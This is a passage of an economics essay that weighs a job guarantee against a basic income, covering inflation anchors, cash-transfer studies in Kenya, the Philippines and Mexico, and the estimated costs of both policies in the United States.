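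In the slump, total income falls by $3,500 a week if the ten people without ordinary jobs draw benefits, and by $2,000 if they take guaranteed jobs. Shops therefore lose fewer sales under the guarantee, though the government spends twice as much on the ten people. The guarantee also limits pay cuts, because nobody has to accept less than $600. Without it, an employer might fill a job at $500 while ten people are unemployed, and rivals might then cut their own pay.

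Suppose that inflation is steady when five people in a hundred are without regular jobs, so that the NAIRU and the NAIBER are both 5%. In the boom there are only two. An employer who needs a packer can hire one of them from the guarantee for perhaps $620, and that person has a recent record of turning up on time. Without a guarantee, the same employer may have to choose between someone who has been idle for a year and a rival's employee who wants $1,050. The guarantee helps only until employers have hired both of the remaining people.

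The government's automatic saving is also limited. Three extra ordinary jobs add $3,000 a week to private pay, while spending on guaranteed wages falls by $1,800, offsetting 60% of the increase. With benefits instead of guaranteed jobs, spending would fall by $900, offsetting 30%. But if the 98 ordinary workers then win a 5% rise, their pay goes up by another $4,900 a week, and the pool offsets none of it. If output per hour grows by only 2%, labour costs per unit of output rise by about 3%, and firms raise prices.

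The government therefore raises taxes until three ordinary jobs disappear. With the guarantee, the three workers drop to $600 a week and keep working, instead of dropping to $300 and being out of work. This is the strongest part of MMT's case, because the same tax rise does less harm to the people who lose their jobs. The country still loses what they produced in those jobs. Mitchell acknowledges that moving workers into the pool would slow productivity growth, and suggests an incomes policy (agreed or legal limits on pay rises) so that the government could keep the pool smaller.

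Palley doubts that the tax rise would arrive in time. Governments take months to decide on a tax increase and longer to carry it out, and politicians dislike passing one. Most countries leave inflation control to central banks, which can raise interest rates within weeks. According to Palley, MMT economists would hold the interest rate at zero and so give up that tool. Mitchell's 1998 paper does allow for higher interest rates, and a country could combine a guarantee with an ordinary central bank. The guarantee would then offer work to people who lose their jobs when interest rates go up, which is worth having even if the fixed wage does little else.

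### Do guaranteed workers hold wages down?

In the example, losing an ordinary job costs $700 a week without a guarantee and $400 with one. If fear of that loss keeps workers from demanding higher pay, a guarantee makes them more likely to demand it. Sawyer quotes two Australian economists, Peter Kriesler and Joseph Halevi, who conclude that the NAIBER must therefore be higher than the NAIRU, meaning that more people would have to leave ordinary jobs before inflation settled.

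Mark Setterfield and colleagues put this argument into a formula in 2023, which Watts and Mitchell set out in order to dispute it. The expected cost of job loss is

*c* = (*p*<sub>D</sub> + *p*<sub>R</sub>) × *n* × (*w* − *σ*).

Here *p*<sub>D</sub> is the chance that the job disappears, *p*<sub>R</sub> the chance that the employer replaces the worker with someone else, *n* the number of weeks before the worker finds another ordinary job, *w* the ordinary weekly wage and *σ* the weekly income in the meantime. Suppose the chances are the same with and without a guarantee and the wait is ten weeks. Losing a job then costs $7,000 without a guarantee and $4,000 with one. For guaranteed workers to face the same $7,000 loss, the wait would have to last 17.5 weeks. If the number of people entering and leaving the pool each week stays the same, a wait 1.75 times as long makes the pool 1.75 times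 as large, or nearly nine people instead of five. About four of the 100 workers would then be doing guaranteed work when they could have been in ordinary jobs.

Mitchell and Wray (2005), in *In Defense of Employer of Last Resort*, reply that employers don't see guaranteed workers and the unemployed as equivalent. Guaranteed workers have a recent work record that an employer can check, so a boss who refuses a pay rise can more credibly threaten to replace someone with one of them than with a person who has been out of work for a year. This raises *p*<sub>R</sub> in the formula, so the NAIBER could be lower than the NAIRU. But employers who like guaranteed workers will also hire them sooner, which shortens *n* and makes losing a job less frightening. Setterfield and colleagues accept that the net effect is ambiguous.

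Some indirect evidence supports the MMT side. Watts and Mitchell cite an Australian study, co-written by Mitchell, covering 1978 to 2013. It found that short-term unemployment restrained inflation more than total unemployment did, and that part-time workers who wanted more hours had a separate restraining effect. People who are working or recently were seem to affect wages more than the long-term unemployed do, and people in a job guarantee would be working. But Australia had no job guarantee, so the study can't show how those workers would affect wages.

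Mitchell and Wray's estimate of the pool creates a difficulty for this reply. They expected about eight million guaranteed workers in the United States, with the number varying by perhaps two million between boom and slump, because a changing economy always leaves behind many people whose skills employers don't want. The six million or so who remained in a boom would be people whom private employers had declined to hire for slightly more than the guaranteed wage. They could hardly threaten anyone's job, so most of the restraint on wages would have to come from the smaller group moving in and out.

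Watts and Mitchell also argue that workers have become too weak to start a wage spiral. Union members fell from 51.6% of Australian employees in 1976 to 12.5% in 2022, and real wages fell after the pandemic even though unemployment was at its lowest for 50 years. This is a fair reason to doubt old estimates of the NAIRU, but a poor one to expect low inflation after a guarantee begins, because supporters want the guarantee to make workers stronger. The economist Taylor (2019) noticed the same tension, judging inflation unlikely if American employers kept holding wages down, but adding that strong wage growth was presumably one of MMT's aims.

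### Skills, imports and energy

The base wage sets a price for basic labour only. A hospital short of nurses can't fill its posts from a pool of packers and gardeners, so nurses' pay can rise even while the pool is full. Sawyer adds that firms may run out of equipment. Drawing on the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, he argues that a country without enough factories in the right places will have inflation before it reaches full employment, and that public jobs designed to need little capital won't build those factories.

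Mitchell accepts part of this. Skilled people who lose their jobs will often live on severance pay and wait for another job of the same kind, which restrains pay in their occupations for a while. Once employers have hired the people who are waiting, wages and prices may start to push each other up. Mitchell and Mosler rely on colleges and universities to prevent shortages of skilled workers, but training a nurse takes years and a boom may be over by then. A guarantee does keep people in the habit of working, which makes them quicker to train for less skilled jobs.

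The fixed wage also doesn't control the price of imports. When oil becomes more expensive, so do transport, heating and food, whatever the guaranteed wage is. Fuller employment can add to the problem, since people with more income buy more foreign goods, which may push the currency down. The MMT economists in Naked Capitalism say that the base wage would help to steady the currency's exchange rate as well as its value at home. But exchange rates depend heavily on interest rates and investors' expectations, so one fixed wage seems unlikely to influence them much. Mitchell's older suggestion of an incomes policy, which would keep workers and firms from trying to pass higher import costs on to each other, is more plausible.

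Wray made the weaker claim in 1997 that inflation could exist alongside a job guarantee but that the guarantee would not cause it. This claim can still hold during an oil shock, provided the base wage stays fixed while other prices rise.

### Raising the base wage

Keeping the base wage fixed would be hard during inflation. If prices rise by 5% a year for three years, a base wage of $15 buys what about $13 bought before. The government must then raise the wage or let its lowest-paid workers get poorer. In a passage Sawyer quotes, Wray expected this pressure and described a higher base wage as a devaluation of the currency. At $15 an hour, a dollar buys four minutes of basic work, and at $20 it buys three. Wray thought other pay and prices would adjust, but that the higher base wage would only be catching up with inflation from other causes. Sawyer replies that this leaves the guarantee with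 no special power over prices. A government willing to hold a base wage still during inflation could get a similar anchor today by freezing unemployment benefits or the minimum wage.

Palley suggests that a job guarantee could be worse than a weak anchor for prices and become an "automatic destabilizer" if the government keeps the base wage's buying power constant. Every rise in prices would then raise the base wage, and private employers would have to match it or lose staff to public jobs. Prices would rise further whether employers faced higher costs from matching it or produced less because they had lost staff, and the base wage would rise again. He thinks a minimum wage that keeps pace with prices carries less of this risk because it doesn't come with the offer of a job.

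In *When the MMT critics jump the shark*, Mitchell accuses Palley of ignoring his published work on buffer stocks and inflation. He gives a better answer in his paper with Wray, where they reject tying the base wage to inflation as poor design. Mitchell and Mosler would raise it in line with productivity instead. If workers across the economy produce 2% more per hour and the base wage rises by 2%, labour costs per unit of output don't change, and guaranteed workers keep their place relative to everyone else. This answers Palley's objection, but guaranteed workers would lose buying power after an oil shock, with no promise of getting it back.

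Political pressure could lead a government to break that rule. Mejia and Albrecht analyse the guarantee in terms of time inconsistency, in which a government can benefit from announcing a rule and later benefit from breaking it. Several million workers in guaranteed jobs would want the rule broken, as would many private workers whose pay would rise with theirs. Yet Congress has left the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 since 2009, through the inflation that followed the pandemic, so governments can freeze a wage for a long time. Most employers now have to pay more than $7.25 anyway, however, and a base wage that far behind would no longer attract many workers or protect them.

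### Prevailing wages and a $25 floor

Pavlina Tcherneva's 2026 paper drops the single fixed wage that the founders wanted for everybody in the pool. She would pay prevailing rates where they apply, above a guaranteed floor, so that a nurse in the programme would earn roughly what other nurses earn. Every job would also come with Medicare, Social Security, free public childcare and two weeks of paid leave, rising with experience. She no longer wants to keep the programme small, but she still expects it to expand in recessions and stabilise wages.

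The revision conflicts with the original theory because a prevailing wage is a market price. Mitchell argued in 1998 that a government paying market prices for everything is forced to use unemployment to control inflation, so only the jobs at the floor can work as he intended. If the programme in the 100-worker example grows to 15 people, with five at the $600 floor and ten at the ordinary $1,000, employers in a boom can hire the five cheaply but have to outbid the going rate to attract any of the ten. That is the kind of competition the pool was supposed to prevent. The ten jobs may be worth having, but they affect prices as ordinary public hiring does, and the government would have to make room for them with taxes or accept fewer private jobs.

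Some of the five may not leave either. In *Would a Job Guarantee Guarantee Jobs?*, a University of Sydney thesis, Sturgess (2016) criticises MMT economists for assuming that people will move to private jobs simply because those pay more. A parent whose guaranteed job comes with free childcare and regular hours might turn down a private job that pays $50 more a week. Private employers would have to improve their offers, as Tcherneva intends, which would cause a one-time rise in their costs.

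Tcherneva argues that Americans are angrier about the long-run cost of health care, housing and education than about monthly inflation, and that guaranteed workers could provide some of these cheaply or free. That could lower what families pay, but it would take years, and the programme would first compete with existing employers for nurses and builders. She also points to post-war Scandinavia, where governments, firms and unions negotiated pay together. Such bargaining, a form of incomes policy, could well restrain wages where a pool of guaranteed workers didn't. It would be difficult to copy in the United States, where only about one employee in ten belongs to a union.

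A floor of $25 an hour, as in Ayanna Pressley's resolution, would test the anchor harder than prevailing wages do. Mosler wanted a base wage close to the minimum to avoid disrupting existing labour markets, and Wray's 1997 example used $6.25 an hour, worth about $13 today. The median American wage was $23.80 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay has risen since then, but more than two in five employees probably still earn less than $25, so the floor would be above the market wage for a very large number of jobs.

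Suppose that 45% of employees earn less than $25 an hour and that they average $19. Raising them all to $25 would add $2.70 to the average hourly wage, or about 8%. If labour makes up about 60% of firms' costs and firms pass on the whole increase, prices would rise by nearly 5%. This rough figure would be lower if firms accepted smaller profits or became more efficient. Mitchell and Wray would call the rise a one-off adjustment, not inflation as economists normally define it, and they would be right if prices then stopped rising.

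Mitchell's own model gives a reason to think a job guarantee with a $25 base wage would not control inflation. It assumes that when low pay catches up with pay in better jobs, workers in the better jobs demand more after a delay. In his account, a guarantee avoids this because a base wage near the minimum leaves the gap alone. A $25 floor would close much of it. Someone on $27 an hour who earned $9 more than a shop assistant on $18 would then earn only $2 more, and would probably want a rise. If that rise led to a higher base wage, the spiral Palley describes would have begun.

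A $25 floor would also make it expensive to hire from the pool instead of poaching workers from other firms. At 40 hours a week, the floor pays $1,000, the average ordinary wage in the 100-worker example, so a worker on that wage who lost a job would lose no pay by joining the pool. An employer who used to hire packers at $18 an hour would have to offer more than $25 to get one from the pool. The pool might grow very large as firms that couldn't pay this closed or cut staff.

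Australia's wool scheme shows what can happen to a buffer stock when the price is too high. The government introduced a floor price for wool in 1970, which Mitchell and Mosler discuss as related to their proposal. The floor rose steeply in the late 1980s, farmers produced more wool than mills would buy, and the scheme collapsed in 1991 with more than four million bales in storage. Mitchell and Mosler say labour doesn't have this overproduction problem, since a higher wage doesn't create more workers the way a higher wool price creates more sheep. But a higher guaranteed wage can still draw workers out of private jobs, and Mitchell and Mosler themselves say that the guaranteed price should be below the prevailing market price to avoid trouble.

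A government could approach $25 an hour gradually, starting at about $15 and raising the program's wage somewhat faster than productivity grows. That would spread the price increases over a decade or so. Officials could stop if the program's workforce grew while the economy was strong, which would be a sign that its wage had passed what private employers could pay. That might happen well before $25 in rural Mississippi and much later in Seattle, where the legal minimum is already above $20.

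## What a basic income would do to spending and prices

The economists who designed the fixed-wage job guarantee think a basic income would destabilize prices. Mitchell and Watts (2005), in *A Comparison of the Macroeconomic Consequences of Basic Income and Job Guarantee*, call it "inherently inflationary". They argue that people would receive money without producing anything for it, then compete with everyone else to buy the same goods at market prices. The payment would not shrink in a boom, whereas a pool of guaranteed jobs should. A generous payment would also lead some people to stop working or cut their hours, so output would fall while spending rose, and firms would bid up wages for the remaining workers. Eventually the government would raise taxes or cut spending, and unemployment would rise. Voters would also press for a bigger payment to keep pace with wages.

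This argument covers fewer proposals than the word "inherently" suggests. Mitchell and Watts accept that a tax-funded payment would add little to demand, but object that it would have to be modest and would leave many people short of work. Their inflation argument applies to a deficit-funded payment large enough to bring full employment. Mitchell later argued in *Is there a case for a basic income guarantee* that a small payment leaves people poor and a large one sets off inflation.

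### Taxes and new money

Imagine an economy of 100 adults that sells 100,000 goods a week at $1 each. Half the adults have incomes of $500 a week and half have $1,500. The government starts paying each adult $100 a week, or $10,000 in total. The lower-income half spends 90 cents of each extra dollar, and the higher-income half spends 60 cents.

If the government creates the money and leaves taxes alone, the lower-income half spends $4,500 more and the other half $3,000 more. Total spending rises by $7,500, or 7.5%. If the government instead taxes all income at 10%, each person in the lower-income half pays $50 and gains $50 overall, while each person in the other half pays $150 and loses $50 overall. The lower-income half then spends $2,250 more and the other half $1,500 less, so total spending rises by $750, or 0.75%. The effect on prices depends on how much more the economy could produce.

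| Room to produce more | Paid with new money | Paid with a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Output up 7.5%, prices steady | Output up 0.75%, prices steady |
| 3% | Output up 3%, prices up 4.4% | Output up 0.75%, prices steady |
| None | Output steady, prices up 7.5% | Output steady, prices up 0.75% |

These figures cover only the first round of spending. Shopkeepers would spend part of their extra revenue, which would increase demand further in both cases, but new money would still add ten times as much.

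The kind of tax matters too. Smith (2026), in *Income Security is not Economic Stabilisation*, an essay defending the job guarantee, accepts that taxes could in principle cancel the extra demand. But rich people pay much of any tax out of savings, so Smith expects that the taxes would have to be large and blunt, would reach people well below the top, and would often take effect after prices had started to rise. In the example, the government could cancel the remaining $750 of extra spending by taking another $1,250 from the higher-income half, so it would collect an eighth more in total than the payment costs. That seems manageable, but it gets much harder if the government wants only the very rich to pay. If a few wealthy shareholders paid the whole $10,000 and cut their spending by ten cents for each dollar of tax, total spending would still rise by $6,500, nearly as much as if the payment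 were funded with new money. Sam Altman's proposed fund has this weakness because it would collect much of its revenue in company shares.

Borrowing to fund a basic income raises spending much as new money does when savers buy the bonds with funds they would not have spent. In *Cash Transfers and Prices*, a South African Reserve Bank paper, Allison and Pillay (2024) warn that funding transfers with public debt risks pushing prices up, but they found no significant effect on overall inflation from South African grants worth 3.5% of national output.

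### Booms, hours and indexing

The payment stays the same in a boom, but the tax that funds it rises with pay. In the example, someone who loses a $1,500-a-week job stops paying $150 a week in tax and keeps the $100 payment, so the government takes $150 a week less out of the economy. The reverse happens when the person is hired again. The tax therefore offsets 10% of any change in private pay, and a 25% tax funding a larger payment would offset 25%. In the previous section's example, ordinary unemployment benefits offset 30% and guaranteed jobs 60%. On those numbers, replacing unemployment benefits with a basic income would make the economy somewhat less steady. Paying a basic income alongside them would make it steadier, but less so than a guarantee with a working buffer would.

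How much a basic income reduces working hours depends on the size of the payment. If people cut their work enough to reduce output by 2% in an economy with no spare capacity, prices rise by about 2% even when taxes cover the whole cost. Yet Mitchell and Watts themselves think it "highly unlikely" that a modest, tax-covered payment would reduce the share of people who work or look for work, because many women want part-time jobs and unemployed people strongly want to be hired. They expect a fall only with a more generous payment, the kind that trials have tested least.

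A percentage tax removes most of the danger of raising the payment along with prices. If prices and incomes rise by 5%, the payment costs 5% more, and the tax also brings in 5% more. Funding the payment with new money provides no such offset. A payment fixed at $100 would buy less each year, and the extra demand would fade. If the government kept raising the payment to keep up with prices, the extra demand would persist, and prices would go on rising until the government raised taxes or the central bank raised interest rates. This spiral can occur only if the government funds an indexed payment with new money and the economy is already at full capacity.

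Mitchell and Watts also quote Pavlina Tcherneva, who argues that a currency will lose value sharply if people can get it for nothing. If they could pay their taxes with free money, they would have less reason to work for the currency. But governments already pay pensions and child benefits without causing a sharp fall in the currency's value. When taxes match the payments, some people get free money, but the population as a whole does not.

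A tax-funded basic income would probably still raise the price level a little when it started, because it would move money to people who spend a larger share of it. That would be a one-off rise, like the one Mitchell and Wray accept for a job guarantee.

### Cash in Kenyan villages

Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County, in rural western Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) used the programme as an experiment to test how the cash affected the whole local economy. One of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity. They divided 653 villages into groups of neighbouring villages. In some groups, chosen at random, two-thirds of the villages got the cash, and in the others one-third did. In each village that got the cash, every household with a thatched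 roof, about one in three, received the money by phone in three instalments over eight months. In the peak year the payments equalled about 16% of those villages' output. The researchers surveyed households and firms, and collected the prices of 70 goods in local markets every month.

Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when payments peaked. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that received no payments were spending 13% more, mostly because they earned more in wages. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of cash added about $2.50 to local output, though the estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out a figure below $1.

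The likely explanation is that many businesses could serve more customers than they had. A typical business outside farming served 1.9 customers an hour, so a shopkeeper could sell more from the same counter and a miller could grind more grain with the same mill. GiveDirectly describes a bicycle mechanic in Malawi who often sat for hours without customers. After his neighbours received cash, he repaired six to eight bikes a day without raising his prices.

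Several of the same researchers have since revised the inflation figure upwards. Money spent in one village probably raised prices in nearby villages that got no cash, so comparing the two misses part of the increase. *Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025), a review of twelve studies from developing countries, gives the new estimate as 1.3%, which is still small for so much cash. But Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024), who made the revision in *Slack and Economic Development*, expect cash to add meaningfully less to output in cities, where less capacity stands idle. In their Kenyan data, larger firms and firms with better access to markets use more of their equipment and their workers' time.

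### Eggs in the Philippines

In the Philippines, the government paid poor families every month for years, and in half the villages studied, at least 65% of households qualified. There, the cash added 15% to 20% to village income, about the same as in Kenya. Rice and sugar prices did not rise, because traders can store these goods and ship them in. But eggs break and spoil, and remote villages cannot quickly get more of them. According to Allen and Gentilini, eggs cost 6% more in the villages with above-median coverage. The Center for Global Development post *When Does Cash Affect Prices*, by a co-author of the Philippine study, puts the rise at up to 25%.

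The price rise seriously harmed families who were only slightly better off than the recipients. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that stunting (being too short for one's age) rose by 11 percentage points among young children in households that did not qualify. The effects persisted two and a half years after the programme began. Across all the villages, however, egg prices rose by only 1.7% on average, too little to distinguish from chance. The harm occurred where the programme covered most of the village and traders could not bring in more food.

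In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) studied about 200 Mexican villages where the government had randomly assigned poor households to receive about $20 a month in cash, boxes of food of similar value, or nothing. Cash had no detectable effect on prices overall. In the poorer and more remote villages, which had few shops and weak links to outside markets, it added about 10% to total income and raised food prices by about 1.5%, though with a wide margin of error. In the villages that received boxes, the prices of the foods inside them fell by 3.7%.

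The fall in prices gives some support to the MMT view that income is less inflationary when it comes with output. But prices fell because the boxes contained goods villagers already bought, and most guaranteed jobs would not produce such goods.

### Evidence from richer countries

Donors from elsewhere funded the Kenyan transfers, so no taxpayer in the study area had to cut back. The transfers were also less than 0.1% of Kenya's national output, too small to affect monetary policy or the exchange rate. A national basic income would affect taxpayers, monetary policy and the exchange rate. It would also be permanent, and people spend more of an income they expect to continue than of a single windfall. The Philippine payments did continue, but they went to villages where eggs were hard to replace, whereas supermarkets in rich countries restock them every day. Smith adds that a small local trial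 can raise prices in the surrounding area, where nobody measures them. The village studies are useful for explaining the role of supply. Extra spending raises output where people and equipment are idle, and raises prices where sellers cannot get more to sell.

The evidence from rich countries, most of which Allen and Gentilini summarise, fits the same account. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it caused no statistically significant rise in prices up to 2015. But the dividend has seldom exceeded $2,000 a year, and Alaskans buy much of what they consume from other states. A study of American food stamps found that a 1% increase in benefits raised grocery prices by 0.08%, and by more where a few chains dominated. Food prices in remote northern Canada rose as the government expanded child benefits, and economists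 who studied the increase think local monopolies were capturing part of the money.

The nearest thing to a national test of a basic income came during the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021, the US government sent most adults three payments worth up to $3,200 in total, without raising taxes to cover them. Consumer prices then rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022. But the cheques made up only about a sixth of the government's pandemic relief, and factories, ports and energy supplies were also disrupted, so it is unclear how much of the inflation came from the cheques. The episode is still a good reason not to fund a basic income with new money while supply is short.

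### If AI raises output and lowers wages

Mitchell and Watts themselves say that firms with idle capacity respond to extra spending by producing more rather than raising prices. Lasting automation could leave much capacity idle. Suppose $60,000 of the 100-adult economy's weekly income was wages and $40,000 was profit. AI then lets firms produce 120,000 goods a week instead of 100,000, while wages fall to $50,000. Workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar, buy $9,000 less. If firms could sell everything at the old price, profits would rise by $30,000, but owners who spend half of any extra profit would add only $15,000 in purchases. Total spending would be $106,000, and $14,000 worth of goods would go unsold.

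A payment of about $187 a week to each adult, funded with new money, would close that gap without raising prices. When the economy was already at full capacity, a payment of $100 raised prices by 7.5%. The objections that a basic income would cause inflation and that people might work less would therefore be much weaker if machines did most of the work.

Such a shortfall might not happen if owners invested their profits, as AI companies now do in data centres, or if firms cut prices until their goods sold, or if the central bank lowered interest rates. The United States also does not look short of demand at the moment, with low unemployment and rising prices. A basic income introduced now would need tax funding, and the government could rely more on newly created money later if inflation fell well below target while unemployment rose.

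AI would also leave some things scarce. Smith says extra spending would push prices up first in housing, energy, health care and childcare. Software cannot add land near a city centre, and data centres compete with households for electricity. If every renter in a city had $187 more a week and builders added no homes, landlords could take much of it through higher rents. Even in the Kenyan villages, land prices were an estimated 9% to 14% higher, although those figures are too imprecise to rely on. Average inflation could stay low because digital services were getting cheaper, while poor households, who spend a large share of their income on rent, lost much of the payment's value.

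A tax on land would recover some of that money. Altman's plan includes one, and landlords cannot easily pass it on to tenants, because it does not reduce the amount of land for rent. Building more homes would help tenants directly. A basic income would also make it easier to move somewhere cheaper, since the payment does not depend on a local job.

### Are the two policies economically the same?

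In *Economic equivalence*, published on Coppola Comment in 2013, the British finance writer Frances Coppola argued that a basic income and a job guarantee would have much the same effect on the economy. Both give people money, so both can raise prices. She argued that people with a basic income would produce useful things too, because most people want to work, though they would choose the work themselves. Fresh Economic Thinking's *JG advocates want a UBI, they just won't say it* reduces the difference to whether an administrator or the person doing the tasks decides which ones count.

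Coppola doubts that the guarantee's buffer would work. If the work is worth doing and the government has no shortage of money, as MMT economists hold, it has no reason to wait for a recession before hiring people. It also wouldn't want schools to lose their teaching assistants, or old people to lose their carers, whenever private firms started recruiting. Coppola expects that governments would instead keep public services short of regular staff and fill the gaps with cheap workers from the job guarantee.

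Her doubt about the buffer is well founded, and Tcherneva's newer design, which no longer keeps the programme small, strengthens it. But the buffer can still do a good deal to steady spending without emptying, as long as it takes in more people in bad times than in good ones. When a firm lays off workers and they take guaranteed jobs, public spending rises straight away in the town where the layoffs happened. A basic income would pay those workers the same amount as the week before. For equal spending in a normal year, the two policies may well put similar pressure on prices, but their effects would differ in a recession.

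This difference is the core of MMT's reply. Smith argues that a basic income provides security but does not stabilise an economy, because it neither employs idle workers nor sets a wage at which the government will hire them. Mitchell objects in *The Job Guarantee misinformation campaign* that a government with a basic income would still fight inflation by putting people out of work, and that the harm would fall on people who wanted jobs. That is a fair description, but it also describes the present system, and those people would be better off with a basic income on top of their unemployment benefits than without one. Alongside a job guarantee, Smith also wants financial regulation, credit limits, and public spending to relieve particular shortages, but a country with a basic income could use all of those too.

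With a truly unconditional basic income, a job guarantee would still mostly make public spending rise in downturns and fall in recoveries. Everyone keeps the payment, with or without a job, so a guaranteed worker still has $600 a week more than someone without work, and spending still rises by $600 for each laid-off person who applies. Smith thinks the two policies together would do worse than a guarantee alone, because a basic income would narrow that gap and make spending respond less to the economy. But spending would respond less only if people used the basic income to stay out of the guaranteed jobs. Few could afford to do that on $100 a week, but many might on $500.

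## What each proposal would cost and how it would be paid for

A basic income of $12,000 a year for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion, more than two-fifths of current federal spending. Guaranteed jobs at $25 an hour for the 7.1 million people officially unemployed in October 2026 would cost about $530 billion, including benefits, materials and supervisors. Both figures are gross costs, before subtracting the taxes and savings that come back to the government. The net cost of the basic income can be lower than that of the job guarantee.

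### One household under each policy

A couple who earn $30,000 a year between them would receive $24,000 from a basic income, and that payment is the gross cost. If the government also took 50 cents of each dollar they earn until it had recovered the whole payment, they would pay $15,000 in new tax and come out $9,000 ahead, so the net cost would be $9,000. As with a negative income tax, the gain shrinks as earnings rise, and it reaches zero at $48,000. A couple earning $100,000 would also receive $24,000 but would add nothing to the net cost, because the government would take all of it back.

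A single person without children who loses a job and accepts a guaranteed one at $25 an hour would earn $52,000 a year. Benefits and the employer's payroll tax add about $10,000, and materials and supervision about $13,000, so the gross cost is roughly $75,000. The government gets back about $4,000 in federal income tax and $8,000 in payroll taxes. If the worker would otherwise have drawn unemployment benefits of $300 a week for 26 weeks, the government also saves $7,800. The net cost is then about $55,000 in the first year and $63,000 a year after that.

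The worker in a guaranteed job returns money to the government through existing taxes, whereas the couple's basic income has a low net cost only because of a new 50% tax. At a 25% rate, the couple would gain $16,500 instead of $9,000, and the net cost would be $7,500 higher.

### Estimates for guaranteed jobs

The best-known American estimates date from 2018. That year several likely presidential candidates, including Senators Warren, Sanders, Booker and Gillibrand, endorsed a job guarantee or something like it (Wray 2018, *A Consensus Strategy for a Universal Job Guarantee Program*).

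*Public Service Employment* (Wray, Dantas and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Levy Economics Institute, estimates the cost of a job guarantee paying $15 an hour for an average of 32 hours a week. Adding 20% of wages for benefits and 25% for materials brings the cost to about $36,000 a year per worker. The report uses labour force statistics to estimate how many people would apply, then uses the Fair model, a set of equations fitted to past American data, to forecast the programme's effects on output, prices, jobs and the budget.

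In these estimates, the job guarantee employs 11.6 million to 15.4 million workers at its peak and costs $409 billion to $543 billion a year. It adds 0.83% to 1.62% of national output to the federal deficit, depending on how many people apply and whether interest on the extra debt is included. In the larger version, the net cost before interest settles at about $326 billion a year, or 60% of the gross cost.

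Part of the difference comes from assumptions about individual workers. Wray and colleagues assumed that a third of the guaranteed workers' pay would be taxed, that unemployment benefits would fall by a quarter, and that federal spending on Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and on the earned income tax credit (a wage top-up) would each fall by an amount equal to 5% of that pay. The rest comes from growth. In the larger version, output rises by about $560 billion a year and private employers add up to 4.2 million jobs, which brings in tax.

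The growth is the least certain part. In their main results, the Federal Reserve doesn't raise interest rates in response to the programme. They acknowledge that if it did, private employers would shed workers, more people would take guaranteed jobs and the government would pay more interest, but they found these effects small. That was a reasonable finding for 2018, when inflation had been below the Federal Reserve's target for years. With prices rising by 3.7% a year, a central bank would probably react more strongly.

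Wray and colleagues' estimate also overstates the net cost in some ways. They think they understated the savings on Medicaid, and they left out any savings from less crime and better health. They say the programme could pay for itself, but they don't calculate whether it would.

*The Federal Job Guarantee* (Paul, Darity and Hamilton, 2018) reaches the same $543 billion using a different method. It starts from the broad unemployment rate, which also counts discouraged workers and part-time workers who want full-time jobs, and assumes that a guarantee would cut that rate from 8.2% to 1.5%. The program would then employ 10.7 million people in the equivalent of 9.7 million full-time jobs. Each full-time job would cost $56,000, with an average of $32,500 for pay, $11,000 for supplies and equipment, $10,000 for benefits and $2,500 for payroll tax.

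The job guarantee proposal lists programmes that would shrink because fewer people would need them, but it does not calculate a net cost. The 2016 budgets of those programmes add up to $574 billion, more than the jobs would cost. Of that, $368 billion was Medicaid, much of which pays for the care of children, disabled people and the old, so the government could save only a fraction of the total.

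Prices have risen by about a third since 2018, so $543 billion then is about $725 billion now. The $15 wage would be about $20, well below the $25 in Ayanna Pressley's resolution.

### How many people would apply

The largest uncertainty in these estimates is the number of applicants, which depends heavily on the wage. The Hamilton Project (2019), an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, counted the full-time workers whose pay fell below several possible base wages. About 5 million earned less than $10 an hour, 14 million less than $12 and 28 million less than $15. Another 16 million part-time workers earned less than $15.

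Wray and colleagues expected almost none of the full-time workers to apply. Roughly 640,000 of them earned the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour or less, and the team assumed that employers would eliminate a quarter of those jobs rather than match the guarantee, for an estimate of 160,000 applicants. They expected other employers to raise pay and keep their staff.

An employer paying $14.50 an hour would probably raise wages to match the guaranteed job. A restaurant paying $9 might well close or cut staff. If one in ten of the 28 million workers had moved into full-time guaranteed jobs, the Levy programme would have cost about $125 billion a year more, an increase of almost a quarter.

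The government gets very little back when it hires people who already have jobs. A worker earning $40,000 in a private job and their employer together pay about $8,700 in federal income and payroll taxes. If the worker moves to a guaranteed job at $52,000, that rises to $12,000. The government therefore recovers about $3,300 of the $75,000 it spends. The country also loses what the worker used to produce, unless someone else takes the old job.

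At $25 an hour, the potential cost is far higher. If 45% of employees earn less than that, as in the earlier example about prices, about 70 million people could get a raise by switching to the programme. If a tenth of them switched, the extra gross cost would be around $525 billion a year. If their employers raised pay to keep them, the government would spend nothing on them, but owners would earn less or customers would pay more. A low estimate of the programme's cost to the government therefore implies a high estimate of its cost to private employers.

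Some people who are not looking for work would apply too. The Hamilton Project counted 47 million Americans aged 18 to 64 outside the labour force, including 9.3 million students and 9 million early retirees. Only about 4 million said they wanted a job, but some of the others might want one that came with health insurance and free childcare. The guarantee's appeal would also vary by state, since 40% of full-time workers in Mississippi earned less than $15 an hour, compared with only 19% in Massachusetts.

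The group concluded that take-up could reach the tens of millions, though that is the high end, because many people would stay in a lower-paid job that offered training or promotion. Nobody has good evidence on how many would switch to a guaranteed job, so any single figure for the cost of a high-wage guarantee is very uncertain.

A government could control the cost by limiting who can apply. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, proposed in 2018 to offer jobs at $12 an hour only in the neediest tenth of counties, at a cost of $32 billion a year. Such a programme would not guarantee jobs to people in other counties.

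### Estimates for a basic income

The number of people who would receive a basic income is easy to predict, but estimates of its cost differ because people disagree about what to subtract from the gross figure. The economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein calculated in 2019 that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would have a gross cost of about $3 trillion, roughly three-quarters of federal spending at the time.

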